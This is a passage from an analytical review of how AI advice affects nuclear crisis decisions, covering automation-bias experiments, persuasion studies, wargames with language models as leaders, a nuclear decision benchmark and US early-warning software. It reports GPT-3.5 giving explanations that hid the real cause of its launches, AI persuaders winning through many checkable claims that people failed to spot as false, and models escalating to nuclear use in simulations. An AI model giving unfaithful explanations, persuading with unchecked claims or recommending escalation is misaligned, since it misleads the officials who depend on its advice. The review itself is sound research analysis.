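An undergraduate thesis directly tested automation bias in a nuclear crisis. Its 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators. These groups believed the assessment came from a language model trained on military data, but the experimenter controlled its content.

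After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The supposed AI was reliable every time for one group, but for another it badly overstated the danger in one low-risk crisis. The fifth crisis put everyone in a position like Petrov's. The indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI reported a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

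| Group | Launched a pre-emptive strike in the fifth crisis | Count that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The counts are inferred, but they are the only whole numbers that match the three percentages and add up to 113 people. The experiment was small, so although the AI with a perfect record probably raised the launch rate, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated increase is about 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 41 points.

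Participants whose AI had always been right also raised their own estimates of the danger. Most of those who launched therefore probably did so because they had come to think an attack was more likely, not because they were obeying a machine they disbelieved. The AI had no evidence that they lacked, so its assessment added nothing unless it was better at interpreting the indicators. Four correct assessments in a row are weak evidence of that, since an adviser who guessed at random between "launch" and "no launch" would get four right about 6% of the time.

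The AI gave a probability and a recommendation together, so the experiment cannot show which had more influence. Even a president who accepted the 67% figure would have strong reasons not to start a nuclear war, since there would be a one in three chance that no attack was coming. An aid that reported only the probability might have led to fewer launches, which a future experiment could easily test.

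Seeing one failure seems to have protected people almost completely, which is a reason to show operators such failures in training. But the failure they saw was a false alarm, the same kind of error they faced in the fifth crisis, so it might not have prepared them for an AI that missed an attack. The final test also contained no true warning, so it could not distinguish participants who had learned to use the AI sensibly from those who had stopped listening to it.

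The thesis has other limits, several of which its author acknowledges. About 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. The results depend on a single final scenario. No group received the same assessment from a human analyst, so people might have followed any confident adviser with a good record, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong term. Three of the 34 people without an AI launched a nuclear strike although the data showed a fairly calm situation, which suggests that some participants found it easy to launch a strike that wasn't real.

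Real officers might show more of this bias or less. They would have far more reason to check the evidence carefully, but they would also be more tired and frightened, and might have worked with the system for years without seeing it fail, whereas the participants had seen it work only four times. A real system could also draw on thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to check in 105 seconds.

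The author ran the same test on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. With no AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but GPT-3.5's explanations may still matter for how people test newer ones. In five of its nine launches, the explanation never mentioned the AI's advice and cited the early-warning data, though GPT-3.5 had not launched on the same kind of data without the advice. Officials who relied on such an explanation would have looked for the fault in the early-warning data instead of the AI's advice.

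### Cadets and the public

In a larger study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

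People with the least experience with the AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The pattern is worrying for governments because a short introductory course could move officials from mild distrust to overconfidence.

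The survey provides less evidence about real experts than its size suggests. Its index of AI background gave the most weight to how much people had heard about AI and used it, and only a fifth to a test of knowledge. According to Kahn and colleagues, 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The people at the top of the scale were therefore mostly experienced users, and a leader who has used chatbots every day for a year may score near the top without knowing much about how the systems fail.

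Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
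| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Agreed minus disagreed that AI is more accurate than people | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets may also simply have been better at recognising the aircraft. In the practice rounds, the public scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background and trust. The groups were also surveyed three years apart, with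 ChatGPT released in between, which may have contributed to the difference.

The figures on distrust need more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The analysis includes 516. It seems to count cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed. If so, 44% greatly overstates how often cadets distrusted good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

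Their most useful result for nuclear systems may be that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Whether that adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The researchers regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description carried no information in the experiment, because they assigned right and wrong advice at random whether or not the adviser was described as tested. Trusting tested advisers more would serve the cadets well if the descriptions were honest. Any AI that a government put into a nuclear command system would presumably come with a record of extensive testing, but Scharre worried that such tests could not cover the conditions of a real nuclear crisis.

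The task also required everyone to answer before seeing the advice, which is one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the experiment on choosing ingredients for meals. Participants in the North Korean crises saw the AI's assessment beside the data, which may partly explain why they followed it more often. The crises also differed from this task in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

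### Officers who distrust the machine

Older and more senior officers seem to be selective about the AI they trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions randomly combined features such as the technology's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy, the rules that governed it and the number of civilians killed.

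On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. They also trusted manually operated systems less than systems with shared control, so trust did not simply rise with human control. Trust rose to 0.70 for the most precise systems and fell to 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Regulation, especially international regulation, increased trust. Adoption by China or Russia made no clear difference, although fear of falling behind rivals is a common argument for adopting military AI quickly.

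The officers gave opinions about hypothetical systems, and none of them had to accept or reject a particular piece of advice. They rated technology for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection, although Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions. The descriptions also told them how many people had died, which nobody can know when a missile warning arrives. An officer who opposes full autonomy might still believe a wrong warning from a system that leaves the decision to people. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

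*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to measuring behaviour. It describes two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a detailed replica of an AI system that a military uses to select targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of distrust, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

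This result may be consistent with the North Korean experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, the Israeli personnel judged recommendations from either the AI or human analysts. The thesis compared AI advice with no advice. The same officer could trust an AI less than a human analyst and still be more likely to launch with AI advice than with none. Testing whether officers behave this way would take an experiment with three groups, receiving AI advice, human advice or no advice.

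The kind of harm at stake may also affect how people respond to an AI's advice. The air strike scenario showed people that following the advice would probably kill civilians, which gave them a reason to hesitate. In the North Korean crises, people faced a threat, and refusing the AI's advice could seem to risk an American city. Distrust of algorithms might therefore be strongest when the machine recommends an attack for military gain and weakest when it warns of an attack. No experiment has tested this idea directly, but if it is right, people may be dangerously ready to trust a nuclear warning system.

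It is also uncertain how operators behave in real wars. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters, described people approving its suggestions within seconds. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether personnel in the experiment had been more careful because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the number of errors reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training operators better would have changed little, because the tolerance for error was already part of their orders.

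Explanations are a less dependable remedy than the Israeli result might suggest. Reducing distrust helps only when the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They report better evidence for designs that make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A commander with only a few minutes to decide would have little time for either, but the warning officers could do some of the checking.

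Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Likewise, experimental findings about one type may not apply to another. A targeting system may produce many recommendations a day, and its users can learn from some of the results. A warning system produces few serious alarms, and its operators may never see a real attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the speed and scale at which targeting systems generate targets as a separate question from how people respond to each recommendation.

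Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little can both be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. An officer who distrusts a false report of an attack may prevent a war. But distrusting a correct report can be dangerous, as it was aboard the Vincennes. For example, an officer might not believe the machine when it correctly identifies a research rocket that looks alarming on radar. Telling officers to be sceptical of AI in general would make this second mistake more likely, so they would need to know which kinds of report the system tends to get wrong.

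These experiments also leave out errors of omission, which may be just as important for early warning. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants could reconsider an answer only if they had received advice. The North Korean test used only a false alarm. An experiment on omission would have to show officers a display with no warning while a real sign of trouble appeared elsewhere, then measure how long they took to notice it. The 1999 flight experiment did something similar, but the task was very different and did not involve an AI that combines evidence from many sources.

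### When the adviser can argue

In most of these experiments, the machine gave a short verdict, but a language model can also argue for a conclusion and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive such systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

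The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them.

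The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

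In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI, talked to a professional fundraiser, or had a neutral conversation, and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to the fundraiser. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said they believed, at least when little money was involved.

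These experiments do not show that an AI could persuade a president to order a nuclear strike. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and they were not told whether the stranger was human. A president would know which adviser was a machine and might have trusted the others for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the AI's advantage may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, or to spoken conversation, which is how an emergency conference works. The AI's advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

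Time would also limit an AI's influence during a missile alarm. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a president could read only four or five of its full-length replies in six minutes, even without stopping to think about them. The finding is more relevant to a crisis that lasts for days and to drafting options in peacetime, when staff may spend hours in written exchanges with a language model. The AI's arguments could have persuaded everyone else in the room by the time an option reached the president.

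When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would be reassuring in an election campaign or a long policy debate, where people have time to change their minds again. It offers little protection against a nuclear launch, because the effect would have to last only until the president gave the order.

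An aid for leaders would presumably have instructions to inform them rather than persuade them. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because in the experiments on policy opinions the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information. A system that tried to brief an official thoroughly might make a similarly large number of claims and have a similar effect.

Language models could also unbalance the kind of debate among advisers that George proposed. An adviser whose language model can produce dozens of factual claims on demand would have a large advantage over a colleague writing unaided, whichever of them was right. Giving both the same system would make the contest fairer but double the number of claims for someone else to check. A strict word limit for every written argument might work better, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting length and speed together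 removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. They did not test the two limits separately, or try either with a group of advisers.

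## Simulated nuclear crises with human players and with language models

Survey questions and short on-screen tasks leave out much of what makes a nuclear crisis hard, such as noise, missing advisers and an opponent who is also making moves. Simulations restore some of these difficulties. When people play the leader without a machine adviser, they show how leaders might use a prepared list of options, which is the baseline for judging any aid. When language models play the leader, the results may show whether a machine adviser would tend to favour escalation or restraint, if a model behaves the same way in both roles.

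### A president in a headset

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the president's code card. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where both were visiting researchers, they collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. *15 minutes to save the world*, by a Guardian reporter (Borger, 2021), describes in detail what a player goes through.

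A siren goes off while the player is in the Oval Office, and a military officer leads them to an underground situation room. A voice in the headset says that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, that they are most likely heading for the American missile silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. Another voice discusses a helicopter evacuation. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general from Strategic Command points to a clock, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds in Borger's session, and warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before it reaches zero.

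A military aide then lays out three options, none of which is to wait. The smallest is a strike on Russian missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. A full-scale version would cause an estimated 10 to 25 million casualties. The largest also targets war industries and the Russian leadership and would kill 30 to 45 million.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". But in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to an interview with Weiner, Riles puts the share who launched at two-thirds, which leaves more than "very few" who did not. Kütt and Riles may have been describing different groups, since the project consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, and Kütt spoke in the last month of data collection. Neither gives the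 number of participants, so their accounts establish only that most players launched.

Players could go beyond the three options they were given. Borger asked whether a cyberattack might have caused the warning, and nobody could rule it out. He rejected all three options and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons only after missiles had landed and proved the attack real. He also took advice to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he died first. Then he froze for the last few minutes of the countdown. He wrote afterwards that perhaps he should have tried to call Vladimir Putin, though Putin is unavailable in the simulation. It is unclear how many other players looked for an option of their own. The transcripts of play and interviews that Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited with an American data archive should make it possible to count them.

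Weiner told Borger that players wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that she thought some picked an option just to end the experience. In the abstract for a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers say their results call into question whether any president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. The reasons players gave are better evidence for this than a high launch rate, which alone cannot support it because a player may have thought hard and concluded that deterrence required retaliation.

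The simulation was also not neutral. Weiner and Kütt designed it in cooperation with Global Zero, the movement that Blair co-founded, and some of its details push players to hurry. The siren sounds until the player thinks to order someone to turn it off, and an aide asked Borger how he could face the country if he failed to respond. The general's warning about the land-based missiles is alarming, but American submarines could still retaliate without them. Weiner's explanation, according to Riles's notes, is that people in a crisis fall back on institutional habits and protect military assets ahead of human lives.

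In other ways the simulation is easier than the real procedure. Borger had about twice the six minutes Blair expected a president to have for deliberation. Inexperienced players may resemble presidents more than expected, because the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills.

### How the list changes the choice

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner tested whether some people launch because not launching doesn't occur to them. Some respondents chose among strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option. By Weiner's account, some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the lowest casualties. A president is always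 free not to launch, so listing that option only reminds them of a choice they already have.

Adding options can also make a strike more likely. The psychologist Paul Slovic, a former Strategic Command strike adviser named Daniel Post and three colleagues asked people about an imaginary war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike would save American troops but kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Respondents could always choose not to strike, but more of them chose the strike that killed 100,000 when the deadlier one was also available. Many people who would otherwise have preferred not to strike chose to do so, although the availability of a worse strike gave them no reason to change their minds. Marketers call this pattern the decoy effect.

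The menu in The Nuclear Biscuit has the same structure. A strike that kills at least 5 million people looks moderate beside one that kills at least 30 million, and Borger called it the "most moderate option" on his desk. War planners could produce this effect unintentionally by including a very large strike for completeness. These results suggest that considering several options is not always a reliable sign of a careful decision. If all the added options are strikes, a longer list may make nuclear use more likely.

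Scientific American does not report the size of either effect, and the respondents were members of the public answering hypothetical questions. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises the concern that the biases that shape supermarket purchases may also affect military and civilian leaders. This is plausible, especially for a tired president who sees the menu for the first time during an alarm. A president who had practised would be more likely to remember that waiting was possible.

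### Players with colleagues and more time

A 2018 study by the political scientist Reid Pauly found that elite players in wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, which seems to conflict with the launch rate in The Nuclear Biscuit. But teams in wargames often have hours to debate whether to use nuclear weapons first, whereas in The Nuclear Biscuit one person learns that 299 missiles are already on the way. An official could sincerely refuse to start a nuclear war and still retaliate within minutes of a warning.

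In the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 exercise on Taiwan, players slowed down to examine the AI's recommendations. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI adviser will always hurry people. It is weaker evidence about a missile alarm, which leaves little time for such checks. Players may also examine advice more carefully when colleagues are watching than they would alone.

### Three language models in 21 crises

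The best-known simulation with models as leaders is the King's College London study reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis, such as a test of an alliance or a threat to a regime's survival. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

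On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Each turn also had a small chance of an accident that would replace a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side would know it was an accident.

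| Level reached on Payne's scale | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more: nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations, with no weapon employed | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more: use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more: threats of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000: full strategic nuclear exchange | 0% | 7% | 14% |

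The widely repeated figure of 95% counts games in which both sides reached the lowest of these levels, but the level for tactical use is 450. Each model led a state 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its copy, and the percentages in that row correspond to 12, 11 and 9 times. In total, the models reached the level of tactical use in 32 of 42 cases, or 76%.

Even 76% may overstate deliberate nuclear use. A leader who jumped from a conventional operation to a strategic threat at 850 would pass 450 without having fired a nuclear weapon. The figure also includes accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Payne's general conclusion still holds, since the models often used tactical nuclear weapons and the norm against nuclear use did little to stop them.

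GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Nine games had no stated deadline and could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had a time limit, such as 12 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median highest level of escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Judging from the percentages, it reached 450 in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a split this sharp only about 3 times in 1,000. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario's story.

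This matters for decision aids because a missile warning always comes with a deadline. An official who tested GPT-5.2 only on slow crises would have found it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might have approved it for fast ones.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concession options on Payne's scale, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

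Payne's procedure resembles structured decision support because it required the models to assess the situation and forecast the opponent's response before acting, and to explain any mismatch between the forecast and the action. The models appeared to reflect a lot but showed little restraint. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and moved to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn, so the warning had no visible effect on its choice. The study did not compare play with and without the procedure, so the models might have escalated even more without it.

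The forecasts are especially relevant to proposals such as Peters's, in which AI would predict an adversary's reactions. They were fairly accurate when opponents kept behaving as they had. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often with more than it had signalled. On the last turn, Gemini cited that record in forecasting an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident then escalated to all-out war.

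Payne treats a second game as the same kind of failure, but Gemini's forecast in that game was better than he suggests. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 apparently chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident then turned into war. Predicting restraint was reasonable in both games, because Gemini was extrapolating from everything its opponent had done so far. An AI trained on decades of foreign leaders backing away from nuclear war could make the same mistake about a leader who doesn't back away.

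### Models that recommend an action

How a model plays a leader is only indirect evidence of how it would advise one. In August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to an adviser's. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five actions to a named nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

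The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. GLM, the Chinese model with the highest total, recommended a nuclear threat in 22% of its answers. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%).

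Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which allows a rough comparison. Payne's games had many turns, so a leader had many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a model answers a single question in the benchmark. Suppose GPT-5.2 had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, the highest rate of any model in the benchmark. Over 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games, it would do so at least once in about 19% of games (1 − 0.981¹¹). But it reached the level of tactical use in all eight of its deadline games. The number of turns therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and most of it must come from differences in the situations and in how the researchers posed the choice.

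The benchmark shows that the models' recommendations are unstable. All five runs of the same prompt agreed in only 43% of cases, and at least four agreed in 67%. In an example that Jensen and colleagues call typical, Llama recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once. A staff officer who asked once would have had a one in five chance of being advised to attack, with no way of knowing that the model usually recommended only a threat. The benchmark cannot show whether the models are too aggressive, because its questions have no right answers, and even a nuclear threat might be a sensible recommendation in some of the scenarios.

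Leo Keay, whose repeated simulations of American nuclear strategy appeared in the RUSI article, thinks abstract games like the one at King's College London give limited insight into real crises. His own scenarios include the conflict over Taiwan in 2030 and a war in 2035 involving the United States, China and Russia. In his simulations, states tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional war in one region, not when the state itself was about to collapse. Their strikes were usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

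Keay's article names no model and gives no rates, so readers cannot compare his results closely with Payne's. He says that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led him to similar conclusions, but he also built insights from human tabletop exercises into the simulations. The model may have reproduced those insights, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

### From playing a leader to advising one

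The rules of a game can make escalation sensible for a player when it would not be for a real leader. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, most by knockout. In an invented example, a player is certain to lose at the deadline, but a nuclear attack would have a 40% chance of bringing victory and a 60% chance of bringing catastrophe. If victory is worth 1 and every kind of defeat, including catastrophe, is worth 0, attacking scores 0.4 and conceding scores 0, so the player should attack. If catastrophe is instead worth −100 because millions of people die, attacking scores −59.6 and the player should concede. A model that treated Payne's crises as games to win would therefore have had good reason to avoid concessions and to gamble near the deadline.

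Payne offers two other explanations for the missing concessions. Training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or the models may have treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The reasons they gave for their moves support the second explanation, since Claude repeatedly wrote that backing down would invite challenges around the world. But the reasons models give aren't always the real causes of their choices, as the North Korea test showed with GPT-3.5. Rerunning the crises with rules that allowed a draw, or that penalised both sides for any nuclear use, would help to separate these explanations.

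The roles assigned in the prompts also encouraged boldness. Payne briefed the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and one scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A model that follows such a briefing is doing as instructed. An official seeking neutral advice would write a different prompt, although officials in a real crisis may well describe it in equally dramatic terms. Jensen and colleagues tested something similar by adding to their scenarios that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear use more often. With those models, anxious staff who described the crisis in their own words could receive more aggressive advice than calm staff would, and could mistake it for independent support.

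The available options also matter. In Payne's games, the models could have stepped back by making concessions, and they never did. In the benchmark they could recommend "no escalation", which hurts the state's pride less than a concession, and Gemini did so in most of its answers. So the models' refusal to give way in Payne's games does not mean that a model adviser would never recommend waiting. The benchmark does not test whether a model would suggest waiting if nobody had listed it, which is probably the more important question for an adviser that drafts the president's list of options. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed options can leave out answers the models would otherwise give.

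The "synthetic foresight" critics blame training text for some of the escalation, but its influence is harder to isolate. The language a model reasons in and the country it advises may both affect how often it recommends nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In their own benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

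This may reflect how English-language writing portrays North Korea, or it may be reasonable advice for a weak state facing strong enemies. Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, an American planner who used such a model to predict North Korea's actions might overestimate the chance of a nuclear threat. Participants in the North Korea experiment chose to strike first partly because of such an estimate.

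Calling a model hawkish also requires a comparison with people. Payne's 21 games had only models as players, so they cannot show that human leaders would have done better under the same rules. Most of the human players in The Nuclear Biscuit launched, but they believed that missiles were already coming. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people directly, using a wargame about the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models in that study could be more aggressive than national security experts, and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games among invented nations, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

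The models in those 2024 studies are now obsolete, and Payne's are becoming dated. The benchmark tested newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne did, but its task was too different for it to count as a replication. Even models of about the same age differ so much that results for one are a poor guide to another. When Jensen and colleagues compared eight models on the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. A government that replaced the model advising it with a newer version would therefore have to repeat its tests, both in crises with a deadline and in slow ones.

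## Decision aids in service and under development

The software American nuclear staffs are known to use is more ordinary than the language models in these simulations, and most of it sorts sensor data or speeds up planning. The government keeps many details secret, and some of the boldest claims come from critics or from companies with products to sell.

| Public status | American system or plan | Purpose |
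|---|---|---|
| In service | Semi-automated early warning | Detects and tracks possible launches for people to assess |
| In service | Planning tools at Strategic Command and Transportation Command | Routing, logistics and managing aircraft and equipment |
| In service | Maven Smart System | Conventional targeting and planning |
| In development in 2024 | Northrop Grumman's machine-learning software | Reduces false missile tracks |
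| Contracted | Rhombus Power's platform for the Air Force | Supports strategic decisions, partly by forecasting |
| Announced | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combines satellite, radar and intelligence data |
| Announced | AI in the command system of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield | Speeds up decisions |
| Alleged | Tools for stopping missiles before launch | Would bring AI into nuclear decisions indirectly |

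### Warning and tracking

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American early warning as semi-automated. Equipment detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret them. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile. Agahi adds that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check sensor readings for signs of a broken sensor.

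Such software might have prevented some past false alarms, but not all. It might have recognised the falling rocket debris that a West Coast radar reported as a missile in October 1979, or the sunlit clouds that triggered a Soviet alarm in 1983. It would probably have accepted the test scenario of November 1979, which imitated a real attack. The faulty chip of June 1980 corrupted outgoing messages, so a better filter on the sensors would have made no difference. A filter can also discard a real missile, especially a new type unlike any of the known examples.

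In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, requested bids for a more ambitious system. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for software that fuses satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and preferably two. The software would issue alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop or an automated system.

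The call does not mention nuclear weapons, and its speed requirement suits missile defence better than a president's decision. Three seconds could matter to a crew firing interceptors but would make almost no difference to a president with six minutes to decide. The normal data rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute is modest for "massive streams" of data, roughly that of one high-definition video stream, though the system must handle bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. Other systems would presumably have processed much of the data already, and the new software would inherit any errors they had made.

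Fusing sensor data with intelligence reports could hide the double counting that turned a 1% chance of attack into 99% in the earlier example. A 90% alert score might come from two independent sensors, or from one sensor and a report that the enemy seems nervous. The call requires transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, so an officer with enough time could tell these cases apart. It does not require commands to keep separate sensor feeds alongside the fused display, although such feeds exposed the error in November 1979.

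Similar projects are under way in missile defence. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026), senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system.

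### Strategic Command and "decision space"

In 2024, while he led Strategic Command, General Cotton spoke of using AI to give leaders more "decision space". He also said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (TechSpot, 2024). He wanted research into several risks, including the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

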